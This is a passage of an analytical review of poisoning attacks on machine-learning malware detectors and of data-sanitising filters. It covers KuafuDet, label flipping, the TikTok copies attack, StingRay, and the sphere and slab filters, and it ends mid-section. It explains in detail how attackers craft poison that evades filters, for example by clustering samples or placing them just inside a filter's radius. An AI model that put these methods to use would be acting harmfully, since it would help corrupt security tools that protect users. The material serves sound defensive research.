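| Yang and co-workers (Android) | Genetic algorithm | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| KuafuDet (Android) | Poisoning, weak attacker | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) |
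| | Poisoning, strong attacker | (1, 0, any, 1, 1) |
| | Poisoning, sophisticated attacker | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

The results on evasion are weak evidence about filtering training data. In those experiments, the defender used a detector trained on clean data to examine incoming malware, either ordinary or disguised. A defender who filters a training set may have only a detector that the poison has already affected, and some of the poison may be harmless software. Limiting queries also doesn't stop someone from releasing files and waiting for the defender to collect them.

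Even for evasion, the table only weakly supports the claim about black-box attackers. Only two of the nine attackers know nothing at all, and it isn't clear that sanitising stopped either of them. One uses hill climbing, an attack that Dang and co-workers devised. It uses binary search to find how many changes fool the detector and how many break the malware, so it needs few queries and, according to Li and colleagues, defeats the limit on queries. The other uses reverse mimicry, which hides malicious content in a benign PDF file. Li and colleagues include it among the attacks that Smutz and Stavrou's ensemble guards against, but their history of the arms race also lists it as the attackers' answer to that ensemble.

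Hill climbing offers some indirect support for the claim about white-box attackers. Li and colleagues reason that, special cases aside, an attacker who knows more can do whatever one who knows less can do. So if a black-box attacker can get past Dang's defence, a white-box attacker can too. But the defence then fails against both, without the difference between them that the claim describes.

A PDF defence by Biggio and co-workers is the closest thing in the survey to a test of outlier detection against a white-box attacker, although Li and colleagues classify it as ensemble learning instead of sanitising. It combines an ordinary classifier with two one-class models, each of which learns one class and rejects whatever falls outside it. The defence helped against a white-box evasion attack but could not stop attacks that made large changes. One would expect the opposite if large changes were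 easy to detect as outliers.

Biggio and co-workers also designed an evasion attack that shows why a well-informed attacker might get past an outlier detector. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to a malicious file's feature vector $x$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(x + \delta, \text{benign}) - \beta K(x + \delta)$$

The loss $L$ is small when the detector calls the file benign, and $K$ is large where benign files are common. The weight $\beta$ sets how much $K$ matters to the attacker. A filter that removes unusual files would probably keep a file with a high $K$, because it looks typical. If Li and colleagues had this attack in mind, their pessimism about white-box attackers makes sense. However, they also describe a grey-box version, (0, 0, 1, any, 0), in which the attacker needs little more than the feature set. By the same reasoning, sanitising would be unreliable against some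 grey-box attackers too.

### KuafuDet's three attackers

KuafuDet is the only one of the 23 defences that Li and colleagues credit with resistance to poisoning. For KuafuDet, Chen and colleagues collected 252,900 Android apps, 10,400 of them malicious, and trained on 8,000 benign and 8,000 malicious ones. Each app has 195 features. Of these, 175 record permissions, hardware requests, API calls and intents (messages between app components), and the other 20 record sequences of calls that make up a behaviour, such as sending a text message or downloading a file. The attackers in the main experiments change only features of the first type.

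Chen and colleagues describe attackers at three levels, each with an "aggressiveness" $C_f$:

- The weak attacker ($C_f = 0.33$) knows nothing about the statistics of the training features or labels, and adds samples with random features and false labels.
- The strong attacker ($C_f = 0.67$) knows which features the defender uses and has access to the labelled dataset, which comes from public sources. This attacker takes publicly available malware, changes some of its features and gives it false labels.
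- The sophisticated attacker ($C_f = 1$) knows the full feature set and has the time and money to change almost any feature, until benign and malicious apps look nearly identical in training.

Formally, if $x_{ij}$ is 1 when app $i$ has feature $j$ and 0 when it does not, the attacker's change $\delta_{ij}$ must satisfy

$$C_f (0 - x_{ij}) \le \delta_{ij} \le C_f (1 - x_{ij})$$

With $C_f = 0$ the attacker can change nothing, and with $C_f = 1$ any feature can go from 0 to 1 or back. A feature can't change by a third, so Chen and colleagues treat $C_f$ as the probability of adding a given feature. The three attackers therefore differ both in what they know and in how much they may change. If the sophisticated attacker does more damage, we can't tell from the experiment which of the two differences is responsible.

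The attacker computes how changing each feature of a sample would affect the classifier's output, then changes the feature that pushes the output furthest towards the wrong class. The attacker repeats this until the classifier gets the sample wrong or the attacker reaches a limit on changes. Chen and colleagues adapted this procedure from research on evasion. It finds samples that an existing classifier misjudges, which may not be the samples that would do the most harm if the defender trained on them. Li and colleagues therefore call the attack "basic" poisoning and reserve "optimal" for attacks that maximise the retrained classifier's loss.

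The real apps that Chen and colleagues offer as examples of the three attackers also look more like evasion than poisoning. One was a malicious version of Polaris Office that declared seven permissions it never used. The classifier labelled the app benign, but labelled it malicious once the researchers deleted the unused permissions. This is evidence that real malware can evade a trained classifier, not that anyone was poisoning training sets.

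### How KuafuDet filters

In KuafuDet, Chen and colleagues flag apps that are similar to certain reference apps and relabel them. Li and colleagues describe KuafuDet, not quite accurately, as removing files that are distant from non-adversarial ones.

They first train a classifier and pick by hand some of the apps farthest from its decision boundary on either side, the most clearly benign and the most clearly malicious. These serve as references. The researchers then compare the training apps with the references, on the assumption that disguised malware has strong features of both kinds. They use three measures of similarity. For apps with feature sets $A$ and $B$, two of them are

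$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad \cos(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A| \, |B|}}$$

The Jaccard index $J$ is the share of all the features found in either app that both apps have. Cosine similarity takes this simple form when every feature is 0 or 1. The remaining measure is a weighted version of the Jaccard index,

$$W(A, B) = \frac{\sum_{k \in A \cap B} w_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{175} w_k}$$

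where $w_k$ is the share of all apps that have feature $k$. Common features therefore count for more than rare ones, which is a slightly strange choice, since sharing a rare and suspicious API call is usually more informative than sharing permission to use the internet.

Suppose a malicious reference app has 10 features, and a disguised copy has the same 10 plus 10 harmless ones. An exact copy would score 1 on both $J$ and the cosine. The disguised copy scores 10/20 = 0.5 on $J$ and 10/√200, or about 0.71, on the cosine. Its weighted measure is the same as an exact copy's, because the added features change neither the shared features nor the denominator. This makes the weighted measure harder for an attacker to lower than the other two, at least by adding features.

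Chen and colleagues chose a lower and an upper threshold for each measure by experiment. An app becomes a candidate if any one of its three similarities falls between the thresholds. KuafuDet relabels the camouflaged apps as malicious and retrains. It also applies the comparison to new apps after deployment and periodically feeds detected malware and suspicious "benign" apps back into training, so the reference apps change along with the training set.

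The scheme depends on the reference apps being clean, which Chen and colleagues assume. But it chooses the apps farthest from the boundary of a classifier trained on the poisoned data. If poisoned apps ended up among these "most benign" references, the filter would be comparing the training set with the attacker's samples.

### What the filter achieved

Chen and colleagues ran each attack with and without the filter, using a support vector machine, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

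| Classifier | Attacker | Malware missed, filter off | Malware missed, filter on | Accuracy, filter off | Accuracy, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | None | 4.9% | – | 94.95% | – |
| | Weak | 8.6% | 5.8% | 93.10% | 94.50% |
| | Strong | 49.8% | 10.0% | 72.50% | 92.40% |
| | Sophisticated | 62.6% | 12.6% | 64.30% | 89.30% |
| Random forest | None | 2.5% | – | 96.35% | – |
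| | Weak | 5.6% | 4.7% | 94.80% | 95.65% |
| | Strong | 41.8% | 11.2% | 76.40% | 92.00% |
| | Sophisticated | 55.9% | 14.5% | 67.85% | 88.85% |
| Nearest neighbour | None | 3.4% | – | 95.80% | – |
| | Weak | 5.9% | 4.1% | 94.55% | 95.45% |
| | Strong | 26.2% | 9.2% | 84.40% | 92.90% |
| | Sophisticated | 45.4% | 11.6% | 72.00% | 90.45% |

Against the sophisticated attacker, the filter restored between 74% and 82% of the lost accuracy across three quite different learning algorithms. But the random forest still missed almost six times as much malware as it did without an attack. Chen and colleagues' main claim, that KuafuDet raises accuracy by at least 15%, is true for the sophisticated attacker but not for the weak attacker, who did too little damage for a gain of that size to be possible, or for the strong attacker against the nearest-neighbour classifier, where the gain was 8.5 percentage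 points.

Chen and colleagues don't report false alarms, but these can be worked out by assuming that half of the 4,000 test apps were malicious. (Their data table lists 2,400 benign and 2,000 malicious test apps, which makes 4,400, but an even split fits the results better.) On that assumption, the support vector machine wrongly flagged about 5% of benign apps without an attack and about 9% under the sophisticated attack, with or without the filter. So in that case the filter neither added false alarms nor removed the ones the attack had caused. Chen and colleagues do expect relabelling to cause some false positives, for example among legitimate apps that send text messages.

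Accuracy is a poor measure for real app stores because they contain far more benign apps than malicious ones. In a separate test with 50 benign apps for each malicious one, KuafuDet's accuracy was 93.75%. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, but a program that called every app benign would have scored 98%.

The poisoning was also heavy. Chen and colleagues mention thousands of crafted samples in a training set of 16,000, and the attack degraded detection of malware in general. They didn't test a backdoor that needs only a few dozen correctly labelled files, which is a very different problem.

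### A white-box attacker who ignores the filter

By Li and colleagues' own coding, then, the only white-box attacker that any of the four sanitising defences faced is KuafuDet's sophisticated one, and the defence is supposed to have worked. In the revised preprint, they list only the (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) attacker in their description of KuafuDet and credit the defence with "training robustness", but in the next subsection they state that sanitising doesn't work against white-box attacks. They don't comment on the discrepancy.

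Part of the explanation may be that they set a low bar for training robustness. Let $f$ be the classifier trained on clean data, $f'$ the one trained with a limited amount of poison, and $\tau$ the score above which a file counts as malicious. Training is robust if, for every file $z$,

$$f(z) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}\left(f'(z) > \tau\right) > 1 - \zeta$$

for some small $\zeta$. In other words, the poisoned classifier should still detect nearly everything the clean one would have detected. With KuafuDet's filter on, the sophisticated attacker raised the support vector machine's share of missed malware from 4.9% to 12.6%, so at least 8% of the malware that the clean classifier caught now got through. Whether 8% counts as small is a matter of taste.

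A bigger problem with the coding is that the 1 in the second entry means the sophisticated attacker knows the defence, which Chen and colleagues never assume. They grant this attacker the feature set and full access to the classifier. When they discuss the filter's limitations, they write that attackers might approximate it by *inferring* its thresholds, and that the reference apps would be difficult to infer, so the attacker doesn't already know either. A 0 would fit the paper better, and with that correction none of the four sanitising defences faced a white-box attacker.

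Even if the 1 is right, the vector records what an attacker knows, not what the attacker does with it. The sophisticated attacker chooses changes by looking at the classifier's output and stops when the classifier makes a mistake. The procedure never computes a similarity to a reference app or checks a threshold, so it would produce the same poison if KuafuDet had no filter. An attacker who used the knowledge could at least discard every crafted sample that the filter would flag. Security researchers call someone who designs an attack around a particular defence an adaptive attacker. White-box knowledge makes the strongest adaptive attacks possible, but an attacker who has it can still run an attack that ignores the defence.

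Chen and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker in theory and give three reasons why it would struggle. Two of these are that the reference apps are hard to guess and that the thresholds move as those apps change. Both points are fair against an outsider, but they rely on keeping the apps and thresholds secret, and a white-box attacker knows them by definition.

Their other reason is that finding the attacker's best strategy is an open problem in combinatorics. To avoid detection, an attacker has to keep the overlap between feature sets to at most a share $p$ of each, so that $|A \cap B| \le p|A|$ and $|A \cap B| \le p|B|$. They describe the best strategy as finding the largest collection of sets that meets this condition. This is not very reassuring, because an attacker only needs a collection big enough to do damage. Attackers already use approximate solutions to the NP-hard problem of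 finding the most harmful poison.

An adaptive attack on KuafuDet may still be difficult, because the weighted similarity doesn't fall when an attacker adds features, and an app has to escape all three measures at once. But Chen and colleagues didn't try such an attack, and apparently nobody else had by 2021. Li and colleagues place the KuafuDet paper among studies that propose an attack and show how to defeat it, and to which attackers have not yet responded.

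## How much must an attacker know before filtering stops helping?

If filtering works against attackers who know little, it should work best against one who flips labels at random. This attacker needs some way to change labels, but no knowledge of the features, the learning algorithm or the filter.

### Random flips

Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, tested random label flips, without a filter, on 216,352 Windows files, 65% of them malicious, with 54 features each. They trained eight classifiers on 85% of the files, flipped 10% and then 20% of the labels in each class, and retrained.

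| Classifier | Test accuracy, no attack | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Support vector machine | 92.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Random forest | 83.7% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| Perceptron | 75.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 73.0% | 72.4% | 62.7% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 71.9% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
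| Decision tree | 59.7% | 51.9% | 40.3% |

Some of these results are strange. Labeling every file malicious would score 65%, higher than the decision tree scored before any attack, and the multi-layer perceptron improved when a tenth of its training labels were wrong. Only the top two rows look like competent detectors getting steadily worse.

Even those two rows are puzzling, because random flips should be easy to repair. Suppose a file lies among files that all truly belong to its class, and the attacker flips each label with probability $q$. A vote among its $k$ nearest neighbours (with $k$ odd) gives the wrong label only if more than half of them were flipped:

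$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sum_{j > k/2} \binom{k}{j} q^j (1-q)^{k-j}$$

If an attacker flips 10% of labels at random, the probability that most of a file's five nearest neighbours have flipped labels is 0.9%. If the attacker flips 20%, the probability is 5.8% with five neighbours and 1.2% with eleven. A filter that compares each label with the labels nearby would therefore find nearly all the flips, except where malicious and benign files are mixed together.

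A nearest-neighbour classifier takes the same kind of vote, so it should resist random flips without a filter. If Aryal and colleagues used the usual five neighbours, it should have lost only a point or two when 10% of the labels were flipped, but it lost eleven. Logistic regression lost nine points, which is about what an undamaged model would appear to lose if 10% of the *test* labels were also wrong. The researchers say they did not alter the test data, but I would not rely on these figures to measure the damage from random flips.

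### Flips chosen to do damage

An attacker who knows more can choose which labels to flip. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* tests the neighbour-relabelling filter against an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its loss function, but doesn't account for the filter. This attacker retrains the classifier with each label flipped in turn and keeps the flip that causes the most errors on separate data, then repeats the process with the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips among 100 samples takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 training runs. On EMBER's 600,000 labelled files, choosing a single flip would take 600,000 runs.

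The tests used 100-sample training sets from three standard datasets: breast-cancer measurements, handwritten digits and spam. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5. After relabelling, the error on the cancer and spam data was about the same as without an attack, and the error on the digits was slightly higher than without one. Without an attack, the filter made the classifier slightly worse.

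A simple filter therefore defeated a very well-informed attacker. The result fits the filter's assumption that the most damaging label flips lie far from the class boundary, among correctly labelled neighbours. The filter also relabelled aggressively, because the experiments required only half of a sample's neighbours to agree. With two classes, at least half always agree, so the filter gave every sample the most common label among its neighbours, regardless of the sample's own label.

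According to the same paper, filters that only remove outliers work less well against label flipping than against poison with altered features, presumably because the files with flipped labels are themselves ordinary.

Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019), in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*, chose flips that should be harder for neighbours to correct. They divided Android apps into two clusters and computed each app's silhouette value,

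$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the app's average distance from the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance from the other cluster. A negative value means that the app is closer to the other cluster, and the attack flips the labels of those apps. If the clusters roughly match the classes, these are ambiguous apps whose neighbours are likely to disagree. The attacker doesn't set a poison rate, since the number of flips depends on how many apps have negative values.

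This attack takes the feature vectors and labels of the whole training set as input, although Taheri and colleagues describe the attacker as weak and without perfect knowledge of the training data or features. An attacker with this input is a grey-box attacker with at least (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) in the five-number scheme of Li and colleagues.

They proposed two filters. One takes a vote among four labels for each app: the label in the training set, a neural network's prediction, and the predictions of two algorithms that spread known labels to similar samples. The other uses the network's predicted label and keeps an app only if adding it barely changes four measures of how well the clusters match the labels. On three Android collections (Drebin, Contagio and Genome), they report accuracy up to 19% higher than an existing defence's.

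Both filters depend on clean validation data, which made up 20% of each collection, compared with 60% for training. In the four-way vote, three votes come from models trained only on the clean data, so the attacker controls just one. That much clean data makes good results less surprising. A developer with one verified app for every three unverified ones might do fairly well by training on the verified ones alone.

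An attacker may not need the defender's exact model to choose effective label flips. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes work by Zhao and co-workers in which chosen flips damaged several kinds of linear model that the attacker could not inspect.

### Five copies of TikTok

All these filters rely on a wrong label standing out among correct ones. An attacker who knows nothing about the filter can prevent this by supplying several similar files with the same wrong label.

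*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who causes antivirus engines to label harmless Android apps as malicious. The attacker doesn't need access to the defender's database or model. In simulations with about 33,000 training apps, the paper tests Deep k-NN, which removes samples whose labels differ from their neighbours' labels, against both scattered and concentrated poison.

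The scattered attack labelled 3,287 randomly chosen benign apps, a tenth of the training set, as malicious. With Drebin's features and a false-alarm rate of 1%, malware detection fell from 92.4% to 74.6% for a support vector machine, from 90.3% to 56.6% for a neural network, and from 96.5% to 94.1% for boosted trees. Filtering with deep k-NN helped the support vector machine and the neural network. At the stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%, filtering with eleven neighbours raised the network's detection rate by 20 points but lowered the trees' rate by 20, more than the roughly 8 points the trees had lost to the attack itself.

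The concentrated attack targeted TikTok. The attacker supplied slightly different versions of the app, all labelled malicious, and succeeded if the detector then classified the real TikTok as malicious. This is the reverse of getting malware accepted as benign. At a 1% false-alarm rate, five versions (0.015% of the training set) were enough for the attack to succeed in every run against four of the five detectors and in 80% of runs against the fifth. Detection of ordinary malware hardly changed.

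Lan and colleagues tested the filter against 100 versions. Two of the detectors use other features. MaMaDroid's features describe how an app moves from one system call to the next, and MalScan's describe which functions are central to the app's code. The table shows results without a filter and with Deep k-NN using eleven neighbours.

| Detector | Attack success at 1% false alarms, without → with filter | Attack success at 0.1% false alarms, without → with filter | Malware detected at 0.1% false alarms when there is no attack, without → with filter |
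|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 100% → 90% | 0% → 0% | 57% → 61% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% → 100% | 80% → 0% | 88% → 73% |
| Drebin, neural network | 70% → 100% | 30% → 80% | 52% → 57% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 59% → 12% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 67% → 14% |

At the 1% setting, the filter was nearly useless. At 0.1%, it protected TikTok from the two random forests, but those models lost most of their ability to detect malware. According to the researchers, the filter misses the poisoned apps because they are each other's nearest neighbours and share a label, so each one makes the others' labels look correct.

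This is a serious exception to the claim that sanitising works against black-box attackers. The attacker got past Deep k-NN without knowing about it, because copies of one app are naturally close together. The filter might do better against the smallest version of the attack, which uses only five copies. Each copy would have at most four others among its eleven neighbours, and the remaining seven would probably be benign apps that outvoted them. If the filter used three neighbours, all three could be other copies, so even five copies could get through.

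Filters that look only for disguised malware would miss this attack, because its poisoned apps are harmless ones labeled malicious. KuafuDet, for instance, corrects labels only from benign to malicious. The danger extends beyond Android. Kozák and Jureček (2025) found in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* that altered benign programs degraded a Windows detector more than altered malware did.

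### What StingRay's attacker knows and controls

So far the attacker has had some influence over labels. Without it, an attacker needs a clean-label attack, which takes more knowledge. The most detailed measurements of how much more are now old. They come from Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, who describe attackers along four dimensions:

- **Features:** which of the classifier's features the attacker knows.
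- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and its settings.
- **Instances:** which training samples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

The framework is called FAIL, after the initials. Leverage covers what an attacker can do, which Li and colleagues' five numbers don't measure. For example, an attacker might know that a detector uses a program's reputation among customers but have no way to change that reputation. FAIL, however, doesn't include knowledge of the filter.

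Suciu and colleagues used these dimensions to test StingRay, the clean-label attack on Drebin mentioned earlier, which aims to get one particular malicious file accepted as benign. Against Drebin, it works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on whatever data and features are available.
2. The attacker copies about ten of the target's features into a similar benign app.
3. The attacker discards the altered app if it would noticeably damage the classifier on its own.
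4. The attacker retrains the surrogate with the altered apps and repeats the process until the surrogate calls the target benign or the budget runs out.

The attacker could use at most 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded against half of the 1,717 targets, using an average of 77 poisoned apps per successful attack. The poisoned classifier kept about 99% of its original performance on other apps, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

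The researchers also built real apps from the altered vectors and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of the 11,847 apps whose original versions its engines still considered benign, 10,536 (89%) kept the benign label after the changes.

### Which missing knowledge hurts most

Suciu and colleagues then took away different parts of the attacker's knowledge and control. They recorded how often the attack seemed to succeed on the attacker's surrogate and how often it succeeded on the real detector.

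| Restriction on the attacker | Success on the surrogate | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Uses a different learning algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Doesn't know the algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Has 10% of the training files | 69% | 27% |
| Has none of the training files, but a tenth as many similar ones | 53% | 21% |
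| Can change only features from the manifest | 32% | 32% |
| Can change only manifest features and has 10% of the training files | 49% | 16% |

Not knowing some of the features hurt the attacker most. Hiding 40% of the features cut the attack's success rate from 50% to 12%, while hiding 90% of the training files cut it only to 27%. Not knowing the algorithm had the smallest effect, at least when the real algorithm and the one the attacker assumed were both linear.

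Restricting leverage is less effective than the paper's discussion suggests. Suciu and colleagues emphasise the low success of attackers who could change only manifest features, but in two of their three leverage experiments the attacker also lacked most of the training data. In the third, the attacker had all the data and succeeded 32% of the time, which is a real reduction but much smaller than the effect of hidden features.

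The difference between the two success columns shows why hidden features cause so much trouble. Drebin's score is a sum of weights, so we can split it into the features the attacker knows, $K$, and the hidden ones, $H$:

$$f(t) = \sum_{s \in t \cap K} w_s + \sum_{s \in t \cap H} w_s$$

Suppose the features the attacker knows about add 1.2 to the target app's score, the hidden ones add 0.8, and the detector flags any app that scores above zero. The attacker plants apps until the known features' contribution drops to 0 or just below. The attack has then succeeded on the surrogate, which doesn't contain the hidden features, but the real detector still gives the app a score of about 0.8 and flags it. The attacker stops too early and can't tell without querying the detector.

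Li and colleagues similarly concluded from their survey that knowing the defender's feature set is critical for transferring an attack from a surrogate to the real detector. The Drebin results support this, but against a neural network that classified small photographs, StingRay succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker couldn't see 66% of each image and 70% when the attacker saw everything. Suciu and colleagues suggest this is because the outer parts of a picture contain little information about the particular object in it. Other malware detectors may be more like Drebin than like a photograph classifier, but Drebin is only one linear model from 2014, so it is a weak basis for generalising.

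Secrecy also fails if the attacker copies the hidden features by accident. StingRay's attacker copies only about ten of the target's features, because an app with too many of them might be labeled malicious. An attacker who wants a harmless app flagged can copy the whole app, as in the TikTok attack, which includes the hidden features without the attacker having to know what they are. Hiding features is therefore probably better at keeping malware from being accepted than at keeping legitimate software from being blocked.

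### What the filters caught

Suciu and colleagues tested three filters against a StingRay attacker with full knowledge of the features, algorithm and training data. The first, RONI, measures whether training on a sample makes the classifier worse, and they adapted it to work without clean validation data. The second, tRONI, is a version of RONI that instead measures the sample's effect on how the target file is classified. The third is Cretu and colleagues' set of micro-models, each trained on data from a different period.

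RONI often ran out of time on Drebin because it had trouble building small training sets that gave accurate classifiers. In the 97 successful attacks where it finished, it identified no poisoned apps. The micro-models rejected the entire training set.

tRONI corrected 15% of the attacks. This is a poor result for a filter with such an advantage, since the defender has to know which file the classifier will get wrong. An analyst investigating a missed piece of malware might know that, but a developer who is screening new training data does not. Each StingRay app moves the target's score only slightly, so even a test aimed at the right file finds little to object to in any one of them.

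The filters did better on two other systems but reduced the performance of both. In a model that predicted data breaches, the micro-models corrected 55% of the attacks and left the model with 91% of its original performance. In one that predicted which software vulnerabilities criminals would exploit, tRONI corrected 40% and left the model with 67%.

StingRay's attacker doesn't need to know RONI's thresholds or validation files to evade it. Using only the surrogate, the attacker can discard altered apps that do conspicuous damage, which is a sensible precaution against any filter that measures harm. Knowing the exact filter would help the attacker choose how much damage to allow, but RONI missed every poisoned app even though the attacker lacked this knowledge.

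Suciu and colleagues didn't test a filter against an attacker who also lacked 40% of the features, so these results don't show that a filter would easily stop one. Their restricted attackers faced a detector with no filter, and the researchers left out the step that discards conspicuous apps to measure the effect of missing knowledge by itself. A filter could have removed some of the poison that got through, but it could also have made matters worse, as Deep k-NN did when it raised the success rate against a neural network from 30% to 80%.

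## How does an attacker who knows the filter get past it?

StingRay's attacker had to guess what a filter would treat as conspicuous. An attacker who knows the filter can run a copy of it and discard every file it would flag, but the remaining files may do little harm. The attacker does better to search for damaging poison only among files the filter would accept. The filter's protection then depends on how much damage those files can do.

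### A worked example

Suppose each file has 100 features, which vary independently with variance 1. The average benign file has a value of 0 on every feature. The average malicious file has a value of 3 on the first feature and 0 on the others. The defender has 1,000 benign files and a similar number of malicious ones. They use a nearest-centre classifier, which averages the files in each class and gives a new file the label of the closer average. The boundary lies at 1.5 on the first feature, and 6.7% of malware is classified as benign.

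The attacker now adds $m$ files labelled benign, each with a value of $r$ on the first feature and 0 on the other 99. The benign centre moves to $\mu$, and the share of malware that the classifier misses becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu - 3}{2}\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \mu = \frac{mr}{1000 + m}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With 100 files placed 30 units out, the benign centre moves to 2.73, very close to the malicious centre, and the classifier misses 44.6% of malware.

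A sphere filter with a radius of 11 around the clean benign centre removes all 100 of these files. But an attacker who knows the radius can place them 10 units out instead. They all pass, the benign centre moves to 0.91, and the classifier misses 14.8% of malware. (The filter also removes about 75 clean benign files. Without those, the figure is 15.6%.)

Shrinking the radius enough to catch the planted files would also remove ordinary clean files. A typical clean file is only about 1 unit from average on each feature, but over 100 features this adds up to a distance of √100 = 10. The planted files are therefore no farther from the centre than ordinary files, even though practically no clean file has a value close to 10 on any single feature.

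This table shows what happens if the attacker always places 100 files just inside the radius:

| Radius | Clean benign files kept, out of 1,000 | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 997 | 17.0% |
| 11 | 925 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 519 | 24.4% |
| 9 | 82 | 16.6%, but nearly all benign files flagged |

With a radius of 9, the filter leaves more poisoned files than clean ones in the benign class. The benign centre moves to 4.9, beyond the malicious centre, so the classifier flags nearly every legitimate program. Even at the best radius, a little over 11, the classifier still misses about 16.6% of malware.

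The filter is still worth having because it caps the damage that a given number of files can do, though it does not eliminate that damage. From 10 units out, the attacker would need about 375 files to do the damage that 100 files did from 30 units out.

The cap gets looser as the number of features grows. If EMBER's 2,351 features were independent, each with a variance of 1, clean files would lie about 48 units from their centre, and 20 planted files at that distance would do as much damage as 100 did in the example. Real features are correlated, which makes the effective number smaller, but a sphere in thousands of dimensions still leaves an attacker plenty of room.

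The slab filter would do much better here, because it measures files along the line between the two centres, which in this example is the first feature. If it removed the 5% of clean benign files that are most extreme on that feature, the attacker could go no farther than 1.96 units out, and the classifier would miss only 8.0% of malware. However, this example favours the slab filter, because the nearest-centre classifier uses only that line too. Most classifiers also give weight to other directions, and a sample can be extreme in those and still pass the filter.

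### The attacker's problem in general

Most classifiers have no simple formula for the damage, so the attacker has to search. The general poisoning problem, with clean training set $D$ and target files $T$, now gains the filter's feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ as a constraint. With $\varepsilon$ for the number of poisoned samples as a fraction of the clean ones, it becomes

$$\max_{P} \; L(\theta', T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |P| = \varepsilon |D|, \;\; P \subseteq \mathcal{F}, \;\; \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, D \cup P)$$

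This is a bilevel problem because its last condition is itself an optimisation problem, so the attacker has to train a new model for every small change to $P$. The damage also has many local peaks, so an attacker who keeps making small improvements can get stuck on a poor one.

Koh and colleagues make three simplifications in the formula so that the problem can be solved. First, they assume that the filter removes no clean samples. Second, they treat $\mathcal{F}$ as fixed, although a real defender computes the filter from clean and poisoned data together. Third, they use a loss $L$ that changes continuously with the parameters, although the attacker cares about the number of errors, which changes in discrete steps.

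The second simplification barely hurts the attacker when poison is rare. In the worked example, files planted 10 units out would pull a centre computed from all the data 0.9 units towards them, so they would pass the filter more easily. An attacker can also recompute the filter after each round of changes, but this raised the error by only a few percentage points on a collection of emails with 3% poison.

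Updating the filter during the attack matters more when there is a lot of poison. When 30% poison was added to a task of distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, an attack that kept the filter fixed raised the error by 1.1 points, while one that updated it raised the error by 7.5. A specialised algorithm from earlier work by Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error by 39 points by moving the class centres until the slab filter no longer worked.

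### Filters that overfit and filters that underfit

Some filters are easier to get past than the sphere filter. Koh and colleagues divide filters into two groups. Filters in the first tend to overfit the training data, so a few samples can change what the filter treats as normal. Those in the second tend to underfit it, because they summarise thousands of samples with something as simple as a centre.

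The nearest-neighbour filter is the clearest case of overfitting. In the worked example, a clean file's nearest neighbours are usually more than 10 units away, while the planted files lie on top of one another. A tight group of poisoned samples can also get past the filter based on singular value decomposition by creating one of the main directions of variation.

The loss filter also overfits, because a model fits a hundred unusual samples more readily when they are clustered than when they are scattered. Fitting one clustered sample also fits the others, which lowers the loss on all of them.

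Concentrating the poison in a few places therefore gets past all three of these filters. Koh and colleagues prove that this need not weaken the attack for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, provided the filter is fixed and its feasible set is convex for each class, meaning that any point on a straight line between two permitted samples is also permitted. If some set of poisoned samples makes the defender learn particular parameters, then copies of just two distinct samples, one per class, can do the same with no more poison in total. Roughly, each poisoned sample pushes a linear model in a direction set by its features, so one suitable sample can replace the average push of many. Convexity ensures that this sample also passes the filter.

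A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. Designing only two samples also takes the attacker much less computation. Poisoning the emails at 3% takes about 124 messages with 511 features each, so the attacker would have to choose roughly 63,000 numbers if every message were different, but only 1,022 with two distinct messages.

Concentrating the poison doesn't help against the sphere and slab filters, because a small amount of poison can't move a class centre far. The attacker has to keep every poisoned point inside the region the filter accepts ($P \subseteq \mathcal{F}$), which requires knowing or estimating the centres and thresholds.

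Features that must be whole numbers complicate the attack further. An email can't contain a word 0.3 times, so the attack first finds fractional values and then rounds them at random, turning 0.3 into 1 with a probability of 30% and into 0 otherwise. This preserves the average but increases the distance from the centre, because the square of 0.3 is 0.09, while the average square after rounding is 0.3. Over hundreds of features, the difference can push a sample outside the sphere. Koh and colleagues therefore constrain the expected distance after rounding. They also repeat each rounded sample two or three times, because rounding scatters copies that were supposed to stay together. An attacker targeting Drebin's vectors of zeros and ones would presumably face the same problem.

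### Three ways to search

Koh and colleagues developed three attacks, which differ in how they avoid solving the two-level problem exactly.

The **influence attack** improves the poison in small steps. For each poisoned sample $\tilde{x}$, it estimates how a slight change would affect the loss on the target files:

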